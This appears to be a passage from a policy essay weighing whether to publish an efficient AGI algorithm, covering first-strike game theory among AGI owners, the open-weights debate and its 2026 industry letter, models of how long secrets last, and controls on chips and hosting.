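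Tyre explains what it means for a fight to favour intelligence by imagining two AIs that each control a fleet of drones, one with an intelligence of 100 on some scale and the other with 150. The fight favours intelligence if the less intelligent AI would need an enormous number of extra drones to make it even, whereas resources matter most if it would need only a few.

Cost matters because the world can enforce a ban on an expensive weapon. Nuclear weapons strongly favour the attacker, and a country can do little against a launch except threaten to retaliate. But they need scarce uranium and a large industrial effort, so only about nine states have them. If a weapon is powerful, cheap and easy to hide, Tyre sees no defence except stopping people from developing it.

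Tyre describes how containment could work if these conditions don't hold. A large number of AIs would punish any AI that broke a rule against destructive behaviour. No single AI could defeat the rest, so each would do best by helping to enforce the rule. This requires that the most capable system not be far ahead of the next, and that the AIs not conspire. Sharing the algorithm with everyone might meet the first requirement better than keeping it secret.

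Tyre nevertheless expects the conditions for a first strike to hold, because the attacker chooses where to fight. If there are 20 possible ways to attack, and each independently has a 90% chance of favouring the defender, the chance that all 20 do is only 12%. Even at 99% each, it is 82%. Each new generation of technology adds more ways to attack. Barten and Martin similarly say that an attacker who wins in a single field defeats the whole defence if that field is enough for a takeover.

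One of Tyre's readers replied that few weapons have favoured attackers this strongly. By Tyre's reasoning, the reader argued, Russia should have crushed Ukraine because it could choose from many ways to attack, but it didn't. German submarines came close to cutting off Allied shipping in the First World War, but winning at sea would not have won the war. A reader of Herd's essay similarly thought biotechnology came closest to favouring attackers as much as Herd's argument requires, and doubted that other fields did.

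Tyre answered that most aggressors want to conquer a country and take its wealth, not annihilate it. If Russia had wanted only to destroy Ukraine, its nuclear weapons would have been enough. Tyre also suspected that people mainly remember balanced conflicts, because one-sided ones end quickly or never start, but was unsure what to conclude.

This exchange suggests that whether others can contain a malicious owner depends heavily on that owner's goal. An owner who wants money, territory or power has to win it and then keep it while thousands of other AGIs resist, so the example of Ukraine applies. An owner in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual only has to destroy, and one effective weapon may be enough. Tyre's conditions also affect small and large owners differently. A fight that rewards intelligence may favour honest companies, because they can train more capable systems. A cheap weapon that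 is hard to defend against is far more useful to a malicious owner with little computing power.

### A first-strike game

Herd describes the contest between owners as a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. In the simplest version, each owner either waits or strikes at all the others. The table gives the value of each outcome to one owner, and larger numbers are better.

| | Nobody else strikes | Somebody else strikes |
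|---|---|---|
| The owner waits | 3 | 0 |
| The owner strikes | 4 | 1 |

If nobody else strikes, the owner gets 4 by striking and 3 by waiting. If somebody else strikes, the owner gets 1 by striking and 0 by waiting. Striking is therefore better in both cases. If all owners reason this way, they all strike and get 1, although they could all have had 3 by waiting.

The 4 assumes that a successful strike is better than peace. It may well be worse, because a war would destroy much of what the winner wanted to own. Suppose that striking alone is worth 2 instead, and let *q* be the chance that nobody else strikes. Waiting is worth 3*q*. Striking is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), which is 1 + *q*. Waiting is at least as good when

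3q ≥ 1 + q,

so when *q* is at least one half. Nobody in this version prefers war to peace, but an owner who expects an attack will still strike first.

As the number of owners grows, *q* falls. If each of the other *N* − 1 owners independently waits with probability *w*, then *q* = *w*^(*N* − 1). For *q* to be at least one half, *w* must be at least 0.5^(1/(*N* − 1)).

| Owners | How sure each must be of every other |
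|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 20 | 96.4% |
| 100 | 99.3% |
| 5,000 | 99.99% |

With 5,000 owners, waiting is best only if each of the others has less than about a 1 in 7,200 chance of striking. If that same share of owners were malicious, there would be an even chance of at least one among the 5,000. In the game, however, things can go wrong even if nobody is malicious, because an owner who wants peace may strike in the belief that one of the thousands of others probably will. If one owner prepares to strike, the rest could decide to do the same, and *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* warns that the first confrontation could set off such a cascade.

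Heavier punishment does little to reduce this fear. If striking alone were worth −6 instead of 2, an owner would wait as long as there was at least a 10% chance that nobody else would strike. But with 5,000 owners, each would still have to be about 99.95% sure that each of the others would not strike. Better protection helps much more. If good defences and backups limited the damage, so that an owner who waited and was attacked got 1 instead of 0, striking would be no better than waiting even when somebody else struck. With striking alone still worth 2, waiting would then be best whenever there was any chance that nobody else would strike.

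### The nuclear comparison

States with nuclear weapons have faced a similar game for decades, and none has used one in war since 1945. The only state to use them did so when no other state had any to retaliate with. Herd accepts that the nuclear standoff resembles his scenario and that humanity has survived it so far, but notes that it involves only nine states.

The nuclear states' record of avoiding nuclear war is shorter than it seems. The nine states have had nuclear weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years. If each had a 0.6% chance of starting a nuclear war in any year, there would still be about a 5% chance of no such war in 500 years. Five thousand AGI owners would reach a combined 500 years in about five weeks, and at 0.6% each they would launch around 30 strikes a year. States have chains of command and populations to lose, so the rate for private owners could easily be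 higher. It could also be lower, since most private owners would have no rival they feared.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the comparison with a nuclear standoff is too hopeful even for a small number of players. There, a state that can retaliate can safely wait, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the paper's model of a race to AGI, whoever first gets an AGI that obeys them dominates everyone else completely, so nobody can retaliate. Waiting also doesn't make a catastrophe less likely, so a player's decision doesn't depend on how bad the catastrophe would be.

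This follows from the assumption that the winner dominates completely, which is more reasonable for a secret project than for an algorithm that thousands of groups have. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports James Fearon's view that countermeasures could thwart a first strike, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. It also cites others who think spies would soon wipe out any advantage. The paper adds that even a groundless fear of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis, as happens in the game when *q* falls below one half.

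AGIs are also harder to monitor than missiles. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that states can check each other's nuclear weapons and work out who used one, whereas companies develop AI inside commercial data centres. States may therefore act on rumours that a rival is a few months from a breakthrough. If training needed only a handful of chips, even inspecting every data centre wouldn't reveal all the owners.

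Some strategists want states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that gets too far ahead, a plan they call mutually assured AI malfunction. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that sabotage could lead to military escalation. It also suggests that a project might use so many AIs to repair its own software that even a powerful state could not break in. Such strong defenses would weaken deterrence by sabotage but help containment, because owners who had them would have less reason to fear a first strike over the internet.

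### Retaliation, alliances and unequal power

The game also assumes that one strike hits every other owner. This may be true of a pathogen, but few attacks on computers would disable 4,999 separate AGIs at once. Suppose each striker can disable only one other owner, chosen at random. If each of the others has at most about a 69% chance of striking, an owner has at least an even chance of escaping. With the payoffs that reward waiting, even thousands of suspicious owners could stay at peace.

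The game also leaves out retaliation. An AGI is a file, so its owner can hide copies in many places. An attacker with an 80% chance of finding and destroying each of ten copies would have only an 11% chance of destroying them all. The owner could use a surviving copy to strike back if they knew who had attacked and still had chips to run it on.

In a fuller version of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the decision to attack depends on how bad failure would be for the attacker. Suppose that victory is worth 10 to an attacker and peace is worth 5. If failure is worth 0, the attack is worth trying when its chance of success is above 50%. If failure is worth −40, the chance has to be above 90%. They think that failure probably gets worse for the attacker as the number of AGIs rises, because a failed attack on one could lead many others to refuse to trade with the attacker. Adding owners therefore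 adds potential punishers as well as potential attackers. But some members of the apocalyptic residual would be no worse off after a failed attack than if they had done nothing, and for them an attack is worth trying at any chance of success.

Monitoring could let owners know what the others are doing instead of guessing. Herd mentions that a group of cooperating AGIs could surveil everyone, but doubts whether this could preserve privacy. Alliances would reduce the number of separate decisions each owner has to worry about. If 5,000 owners formed ten reliable alliances, each alliance would have to be about 93% sure of every other alliance, whereas without alliances each owner would have to be 99.99% sure of every other owner. But an alliance is reliable only if it can restrain its own members, which would be difficult with 500 of them.

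Unequal power has a similar effect. An owner with one chip could rarely disable a company with 10,000, so for many kinds of attack the large owners would worry mainly about each other. If there were 20 of them, each would need to be about 96.4% sure of each of the others. That is still a demanding standard, but rival states have managed with less confidence in each other. Herd's contest is therefore more likely among governments and very large companies than among thousands of people with small machines.

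A small malicious owner would be dangerous because releasing a pathogen, for example, doesn't require defeating 4,999 other AGIs or guessing what their owners are planning. The honest majority could help by preparing defences and reporting suspicious purchases, but its extra chips would not let it see inside a private machine.

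## Reasons to publish and reasons to withhold

Someone who discovered an efficient AGI algorithm could delay all these dangers by keeping it secret. But then a single company or government would have an ability nobody else could match, and many supporters of openness fear that more than they fear malicious owners.

### The fear of a monopoly

In January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that the company's long-term aim at the time was to build general intelligence and "open source it responsibly" (VentureBeat). Later that year he called open source "necessary for a positive AI future", partly because it would keep power from being concentrated in a few companies (Fortune, 2025).

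By July 2025 Zuckerberg was more cautious. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* he still wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence as widely as possible, but said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Early in 2026 Meta declined to release the weights of its model Muse Spark because of safety concerns, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026). In July 2026 he wrote an article asking whether a few institutions or everyone would have access to superintelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026).

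In Zuckerberg's longest statement, published on 10 August 2026, he wrote that the case for an extreme concentration of power "seems inherently problematic", since trusting an absolute power to be kind has not ended well in the past, according to The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026). The same day, Meta announced that it was opening the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer. It also promised the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 and gave its independent board the power to approve safety criteria for releases, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta now decides model by model, a weaker commitment than its January 2024 plan.

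Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a more general case in *I support it only if it's open source* (2025). He was thinking of technologies such as life extension and genetic enhancement, which might otherwise be available only to the rich and powerful. If they were open source, people anywhere could use them, produce them and check that they do what the supplier claims. Users would also be protected if the supplier went bankrupt or switched off a feature. The alternative is to have gatekeepers allow good uses and block bad ones, but Buterin doubts that trustworthy gatekeepers exist. One of his examples is the Soviet Union, which ran a large biological weapons programme despite having signed the treaty against such weapons. He also expects national governments to control the gatekeepers, and no powerful body has a duty to ensure equal access between countries.

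Yet Buterin lists superintelligent AI among the few technologies he would not push forward, along with weapons and gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. He accepts that giving everyone nuclear weapons would end nuclear inequality but almost certainly kill billions of people. He suggests developing a technology openly if it threatens to concentrate power, and considering whether to develop it at all if so many people could abuse it that only locked-down control would feel safe. An efficient AGI algorithm fits both descriptions. Someone who had already found it could no longer choose not to develop it, but they could destroy their notes and hope nobody else found it.

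### The letter of July 2026

The launch of Kimi K3 prompted American technology companies to jointly defend open-weight models. The Trump administration was considering action against such models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The first version of the companies' 24 July letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories. PPC Land soon counted 77, and there were more than 270 by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

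The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced AI without paying to train it, and that competition spreads the gains. They describe a small number of closed models as "single points of failure" that attackers can breach and that may go wrong in ways outsiders can't detect. They add that open models let many teams look for flaws and develop safeguards, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but reject prohibition as the answer. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also argues that open models make it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information.

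The attack on Hugging Face supports the argument about defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that the company's investigators used AI agents to examine more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. After closed models refused to help, the investigators ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. Commey cautions that this is one incident and that nobody has measured how often closed models refuse such work.

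Many of the signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and cloud companies rent those chips out. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that critics accuse Anthropic, which did not sign, of disparaging open models to protect its business from cheaper competition. It also reports claims that OpenAI, which did sign, was still lobbying against open weights.

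### From weights to an algorithm

The letter is about open-weight models, but its argument against concentrated power applies even more strongly to an AGI algorithm. The company with the best model today has rivals a few months behind, whereas the only holder of an efficient AGI algorithm might have no rival for years and could use that time to make its system much stronger.

However, a handful of independent companies or governments could prevent a monopoly by checking one another, and the fear of a first strike is easier to manage among five owners than among 5,000. Five owners might still collude, which thousands could hardly do. Publication is therefore the surest protection against a monopoly, but it also results in the largest number of malicious owners.

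Outside scrutiny is a weaker reason to publish an algorithm. Outsiders might find a flaw that its discoverers missed, and Bostrom suggests that outsiders could help more with safety than with performance. A developer can easily fool itself about whether its AI is safe, but it soon finds out whether the AI works. However, a few dozen invited experts could review a short program without it being published.

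In 2016, Krakovna argued that releasing all the code needed to run an AGI would be extremely unsafe, but that releasing none would also be a mistake. As a compromise, she proposed that a developer publish the code that defines what its AGI is trying to achieve and withhold the code that makes it good at achieving it. The public could then check whose values the AGI serves. This suits a developer that runs one AGI on everyone's behalf, but it does little for people who don't want that developer in charge. Krakovna also admitted that outsiders would find it hard to verify how much a company had shared.

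The benefits of AGI could be enormous. Fortune (2026) quotes Zuckerberg as promising that everyone will soon have "invention superpowers". Most people could get these benefits by renting access, as they do with closed models now, so publication would mainly help those, possibly many, whom the developer overcharged, refused or cut off. Commey points out that a developer earns money by keeping customers dependent on it, so it may restrict access more than is good for society. A developer may also publish too much, for instance when a release hurts a competitor and the harm from misuse falls on other people.

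An algorithm is less convenient for defenders than weights are. Hugging Face's investigators could download a finished model during an emergency, but with only an algorithm they would have had to train one first. The developer could help more by giving selected defenders a finished AGI.

### A tighter race

Bostrom's 2017 analysis fits the scenario better than the letter does, because it covers source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He distinguished the control problem, or alignment, from the *political problem* of getting the people who control an AI to use it for the common good. Openness helps with the political problem by making it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits, but he thought it would make the control problem harder because developers would compete more closely.

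Suppose a safety method takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system works. A developer with a one-year lead can wait without losing its lead. If its rivals have the same code and are one month behind, waiting gives the lead to somebody less careful. Some safety methods also make a system less effective. If the safe version runs a hundred times slower, only a developer far ahead of the others can use it. Bostrom expects that if enough teams compete, at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

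In the scenario, somebody has already built an AGI, so publishing the algorithm would end the race to be first. But it could start a new race, to improve the algorithm, in which any owner who stopped to run tests would fall behind.

Openness may also bring advanced AI sooner. Bostrom thought this would leave less time for safety research, which benefits less from openness than other research does because much of it is likely to be public already. But earlier AI could save lives, and he notes that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year. If an AGI could prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths a year, delaying it by one year would result in 30 million more deaths. If only the eight billion people now alive counted, the delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.4 percentage points. If future generations counted too, a much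 smaller reduction would be enough. Withholding the algorithm would also do less harm than delaying AGI, because the developer could let people use its system without publishing how it works.

Bostrom also doubted that preventing a monopoly would be enough. Openness reduces the chance of a *singleton*, his term for a world with a single decision-making body at the highest level. A singleton could be a dictatorship or a democratic world government. He thought the world might need one if a future weapon were cheap to build and too expensive to defend against. He concluded that closer competition would probably raise the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its future.

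The case for publishing depends heavily on timing. Research done long before AGI would have spread by the time it mattered even if its developer had withheld it, so a developer could share its early work and stop as AGI gets close. Sutskever described a similar plan in his email of January 2016. But a developer who can stop sharing at any time has not made a credible promise to share AGI, and that promise was one of the main attractions of openness. Bostrom saw no such conflict over methods for keeping AI safe, and wanted developers to share them as long as this did not reveal too much else.

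### Amodei's objection to the letter

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, explained why he refused to sign in a post that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. He said he had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and described those without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". But he rejected the signatories' claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. He feared that a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic weapon, whereas building defences would take years even in the best case. He wanted both open and closed models to be tested before release to settle such questions.

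Amodei's distinction between harmless and dangerous models is hard to apply to an algorithm, because the same algorithm can train either kind. But an algorithm that produces AGI would certainly count as having dangerous capabilities.

His greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. He thinks this danger doesn't depend on whether the government's models are open, because the worst one might be trained in secret and handed to an army. Openness would matter a great deal for an AGI algorithm, however, because a state with hundreds of thousands of chips could use a published one to train far stronger systems than any private owner could. But if the state had already stolen or rediscovered the algorithm, publishing it would give the state nothing new, and withholding it would keep it only from others.

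Fortune (2026) reported that in August Amodei objected to a "false choice" between regulation that concentrates power and the wide distribution of AI. A developer has options between complete secrecy and publication, but their value depends on how long the algorithm would stay secret.

### How long a secret would last

Other people might obtain a secret algorithm through rediscovery, a leak or theft. If each happens at a constant rate, independently of the others, the rates add up. Suppose the rates are 0.2 a year for rediscovery, 0.3 for leaks and 0.5 for theft. The total is 1 a year, so the secret would last one year on average. If better security cut the rate of theft to 0.1, the secret would last about 20 months on average.

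Who gets the algorithm matters as much as when, and withholding it can keep the number of owners low even if the most capable rivals still get it. A state that stole the algorithm would probably keep it secret, and a company that rediscovered it might sell access without revealing how its system worked. In either case there would be two owners, and the criminal groups and lone extremists who depend on publication would still not have the algorithm.

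Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models lag closed ones by four months on average, and AISI estimated in July that the lag is four to seven months for hacking tasks. These estimates suggest that rivals catch up quickly, though AISI's evidence is weaker for long simulated attacks than for short tasks because it has only a few long ones. But these lags might not predict how long an algorithm would stay secret, for several reasons.

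Developers trailing the leaders get a lot of help today, because the leading models all descend from published designs and rivals can distil them by training on their output. Amodei thinks distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's even though China has fewer chips. If a company used an algorithm only internally, outsiders would have no output to train on and might not even know the algorithm existed.

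The published lags are also measured from one model's release to another's, so they don't include the time the leader spent using its model privately before releasing it.

The average lag between language models is poor evidence of how long a single algorithm would take to rediscover. If 200 groups were looking for it and each had a 1% chance of finding it in a year, the first rediscovery would take about six months on average. If each had a 0.01% chance, it would take about 50 years. A four-month lag between language models is consistent with either case, because the models' developers already know the main idea. The secret could also last less than four months if an employee took it to a competitor.

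### Whom withholding delays

Commey's paper contains the most detailed attempt to work out what withholding achieves. He assumes that a laboratory already has a model with both harmful and peaceful uses, and compares four policies. The laboratory can keep the model under its own control, give selected defenders an early copy and publish the weights later, publish the weights at once with safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions.

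The mathematical model has three groups of users. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can steal an AI model, distil one or find a foreign substitute. Opportunistic attackers mostly have to wait for a public release. Defenders are spread across many organisations. If the laboratory withholds its AI model, the chance that a group still lacks an adequate substitute after *t* years is e^(−*λt*), where *λ* is the rate at which the group finds one. The average wait is 1/*λ* years. In the main case, *λ* is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43.

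If access to the model adds an amount *q* to a group's capability, then publishing it adds an expected

ΔC = q × e^(−λt)

to what the group would otherwise have after *t* years. With *q* = 1 and *t* = 1, publication adds 0.39 for the sophisticated adversaries and 0.50 for the defenders. Withholding would therefore hold back defenders more than the adversaries who most worry governments. But opportunistic attackers have a *λ* near zero, so publication adds nearly 1 for them, more than for anyone else.

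To compare the policies, Commey defines the value of a policy *r* to society as

W(r) = ∫ e^(−ρt) × [b_r(t) − H_r(t)] dt − I_r,

with the integral running from now into the indefinite future. Here *b_r* is the benefit per year, *H_r* is the expected harm per year, and *I_r* is a one-time cost for losses that arise because nobody can recall a release. The discount rate *ρ* is 0.35, so a harm one year away counts for 30% less than the same harm now, and a harm ten years away counts for only 3% as much.

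In a simplified version of the model, there may be a threshold above which publishing beats keeping control. It is

λ* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ).

Commey calculates *θ* by taking how much worse publishing would be than control if sophisticated adversaries could never get a substitute, and dividing that by the total discounted harm they would do if they had the capability from the start. If *θ* is 0.5, publishing is better when these adversaries would find a substitute within about 2.9 years on average. If *θ* is 0.9, they would have to find one in under four months on average for publishing to be better. If *θ* is 1 or more, control is better however fast they would find one.

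Giving defenders an early copy helps only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate *μ* and the laboratory publishes after *τ* years, the chance of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where *λ* is the sophisticated adversaries' rate. With the main case's *μ* of 2.5, which means an average of about five months to deploy, a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders needed two years and adversaries only three months, it would succeed 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely would hardly help.

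The full version of the model has more complicated assumptions about harm. Commey ran it for the main case and for 2,048 other combinations of assumptions. Values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Value in the main case | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Early copy for defenders, then publication with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate publication with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
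| Laboratory keeps control | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate publication with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Commey chose the ranges to illustrate competing effects and did not estimate them from data, so the percentages are not probabilities. Control was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. The results also depend heavily on the assumed level of opportunistic misuse. Control was best in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of that range and in 38.2% in the highest quarter.

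For an AGI algorithm, the case for publication looks much weaker than these results suggest. Commey assumes in the main case that removable safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. Someone training a system from published code could leave them out, so releasing an algorithm would resemble publication with minimal restrictions, the worst policy in the main case. The one-time cost might also be far higher. If it rose from 0.38 to about 0.73 for immediate publication with safeguards, control would become better than that policy, and the possible loss of civilisation could justify a much larger increase. Commey leaves the reader to supply the cost of such catastrophes.

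### When several groups hold the algorithm

If several groups have the algorithm, whether through rediscovery, theft or deliberate sharing, the one keenest to publish can decide for all of them. Suppose ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of judging that they should publish. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The others could not undo it, even if they all thought it a terrible mistake. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

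| Groups holding the algorithm | If each has a 1% chance of publishing | If each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 50 | 39% | 99.5% |

Harmful publication can happen even if every group with the algorithm means well. Suppose publication has a true value of −1, and each group estimates that value with a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A group publishes if its estimate is above zero. A single group would make this mistake about 16% of the time, but with ten groups the chance that at least one does is about 82%. The group that publishes would tend to be the one that most overestimated the value.

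If the groups read the same arguments and trust the same experts, their judgements will not be independent. If all ten always agreed, the chance of publication would stay at 10%. Having more holders can also help when publication is right, because a single group that sees this can publish even if the other nine disagree.

If all ten groups agreed to publish only when at least six were in favour, the chance of publication would fall from 65% to about 1 in 6,800. If just one group promised never to publish, the chance would fall only to 61%. That group might therefore be tempted to use the excuse that somebody else will publish anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe rejected.

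Leaders who made such an agreement would still have to rely on their staff. If 50 people in each of the ten groups knew the algorithm, and each had a 0.2% chance of releasing it against orders, the chance of publication would be back at about 63%.

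## Measures that could limit the spread or the damage

Several measures could work before a release, including an agreement not to publish. Others would slow the spread afterwards or reduce the harm that malicious owners can do. How well most of these measures work depends on how much hardware training needs. A training run of 500,000 GPU-months needs a very large data centre. A run of 1,000 GPU-months takes ten months on a hundred chips, which fit in a few racks. A run of one GPU-month needs only one chip, which could be in somebody's bedroom.

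### Before release

In all three cases, secrecy protects a short program and the ideas behind it, but a leak does more damage when the hardware is cheap. A thief who steals an algorithm that needs a data centre still has to find 100,000 chips, but could start running a one-chip algorithm the same evening. An algorithm that runs on cheap hardware is also more likely to be discovered outside a large company, because a graduate student can afford the experiments, and the student has no security department and has been taught to publish.

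American physicists tried secrecy in 1940, when they agreed to hold back papers on nuclear fission. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that the field's leading scientists had stopped publishing, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it in 1942. A similar silence would be harder to notice in AI, since the large companies already publish little about their best models.

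Reviewers could also check papers for danger before publication. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave the methods out of two papers on H5N1 bird flu, which researchers had altered so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The board changed its mind three months later, and both papers appeared in 2012. Reviewers might find an AGI algorithm harder to catch than a virus already known to be dangerous, because the algorithm could look harmless at first.

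Seger and colleagues recommend that developers and others agree on detailed standards for when to release each component of a model, and that risk assessors consider how outsiders could alter the model. An assessor of an AGI algorithm would have to consider every system that someone could train with it.

Seger and colleagues also suggest alternatives to open release, such as releasing a model in stages or letting researchers and customers use it through a service. The discoverer of an AGI algorithm could similarly rent out a finished AGI or train systems for customers on its own servers. Seger and colleagues expect that some models too risky to open at first will become safe to open later, as society gets better at coping with them.

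A US government order in June 2026 showed how quickly an AI service can be stopped. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreigner use its Mythos and Fable models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The order came after researchers had reportedly found a way round the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, and on 1 July Fable came back with extra safeguards.

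Nobody could have done this with weights that people had already downloaded. But the episode gave other countries a reason to want weights they can download. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned that a United States able to "turn off the switch" overnight would damage the economies that build on American AI, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A government that fears losing access may support publication, or look for the algorithm on its own.

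### Chips and the companies that rent them

Once the algorithm is public, governments can still try to control the hardware. Several rules regulate models based on how much computation was used to train them. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that China's draft export controls use the same threshold as a Californian law, SB 53. The EU's AI Act and the European Commission's guidelines on it also set thresholds.

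| Rule | Threshold | Equivalent in GPU-months |
|---|---|---|
| EU guideline for counting a model as general-purpose | 10^23 FLOP | 100 |
| EU presumption that a model poses a systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 |
| California's SB 53 and China's draft export controls | 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 |

A training run of 500,000 GPU-months is above all three thresholds. A run of 1,000 GPU-months is above only the lowest, and Byrnes's estimate of five to twenty GPU-months is below all three. Governments could lower the thresholds, but a threshold of 10^21 FLOP would require them to regulate a great many ordinary research projects.

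Some rules instead restrict access to large amounts of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes an American rule of 16 November 2026 meant to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in other countries. Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre that will give companies from China, Russia and certain other countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. At that limit, a run of 500,000 GPU-months would take over 55 years, but a run of 1,000 GPU-months would take 40 days. The rule also requires data centres to check who owns their customers, but this would not reveal a malicious customer from Europe or America.

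Smugglers can also get around chip controls. US officials suspected the Singapore company Megaspeed of diverting restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce agents investigated the company for months before the case passed to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November. Nvidia has since said it will require some foreign cloud companies to verify where its chips are. These checks would make it harder to hide 100,000 chips, and perhaps even a hundred, but governments have never tried to track every gaming card.

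Cloud companies could look for AGI training runs. Publication would help them a little by showing them what the program looks like, although a customer could rewrite it. Suppose customers rent chips for ten million projects a month, and a thousand of these are AGI training runs. A test that recognised 99% of the AGI runs and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others would raise about 990 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. If 0.1% of the AGI owners were malicious, there would be about one malicious owner among roughly 11,000 alarms.

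Monitoring by cloud companies would work much better for the largest runs than for smaller ones. Few customers rent 100,000 chips, so a cloud company could ask each of them what it was doing. A customer who needed 100 chips could hide the size of the run by renting ten from each of ten providers, unless the chips had to exchange too much data to work well apart. Someone who ran the algorithm on a chip at home would not appear in any cloud company's records.

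Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, told Canadian MPs that there should be a framework for knowing who can train "a genius in a data centre", and that developers should open-source all models that don't pose the risks of such a system (openparliament.ca). The framework is practical only if training requires a data centre.

### Websites that host the files

Governments could order websites such as Hugging Face and GitHub to remove the algorithm. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* argues that withdrawing an open-weight model would have no practical effect, because copies would remain online. An algorithm would be even harder to remove from circulation, because it is small enough to send by email.

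Hosting websites may have more influence over casual users. Deepfake models were much rarer on Hugging Face than on Civitai, which had looser rules. If the main websites refused to carry the algorithm, some merely curious people would not look for it elsewhere, but those who wanted to do serious harm would.

Removing copies of finished AGIs would be more useful than removing the algorithm. If training an AGI takes a data centre but running it takes only one chip, publishing the weights would create far more new owners than publishing the algorithm did. The files may be large, and a few people may make most of the copies that are convenient to use, as three accounts did with language models that lacked safeguards. Removing those people's uploads could slow the spread by days or weeks, which might be long enough to fix an urgent software flaw.

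### Preparing for attacks

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments should expect dangerous capabilities to spread. The first developer to reach a capability usually needs a great deal of computing power, and the cost then falls until many others can afford it. She called the time in between an *adaptation buffer* and wanted society to use it to prepare. Trying to stop the spread would require increasingly intrusive controls as the cost fell.

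If training an AGI at first took 500,000 GPU-months and efficiency tripled every year, a group that could afford only 1,000 GPU-months would have to wait nearly six years. That would give defenders enough time to replace old hospital computers and build vaccine factories. If the published algorithm needed only one chip, defenders would have only as long as the first training runs took, unless the developer had warned them before publishing.

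American officials have begun to use the buffer to defend against hacking. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026). Some of the first organisations allowed to use Mythos 5 again after the June order run or defend such infrastructure. They can use the model to find flaws before criminals have an equally capable one.

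*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, starts from the same difficulty as Toner's essay, which is that controlling which AI systems people build and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Such control also blocks good uses as well as bad ones. The paper therefore focuses on reducing the harm once a capability has spread. Society can make a harmful use less likely (avoidance), stop the use from causing harm (defence), or limit the damage afterwards (remedy). For an attack on a hospital's computers, these could be, in order, a credible threat of prosecution, prompt software updates and good backups.

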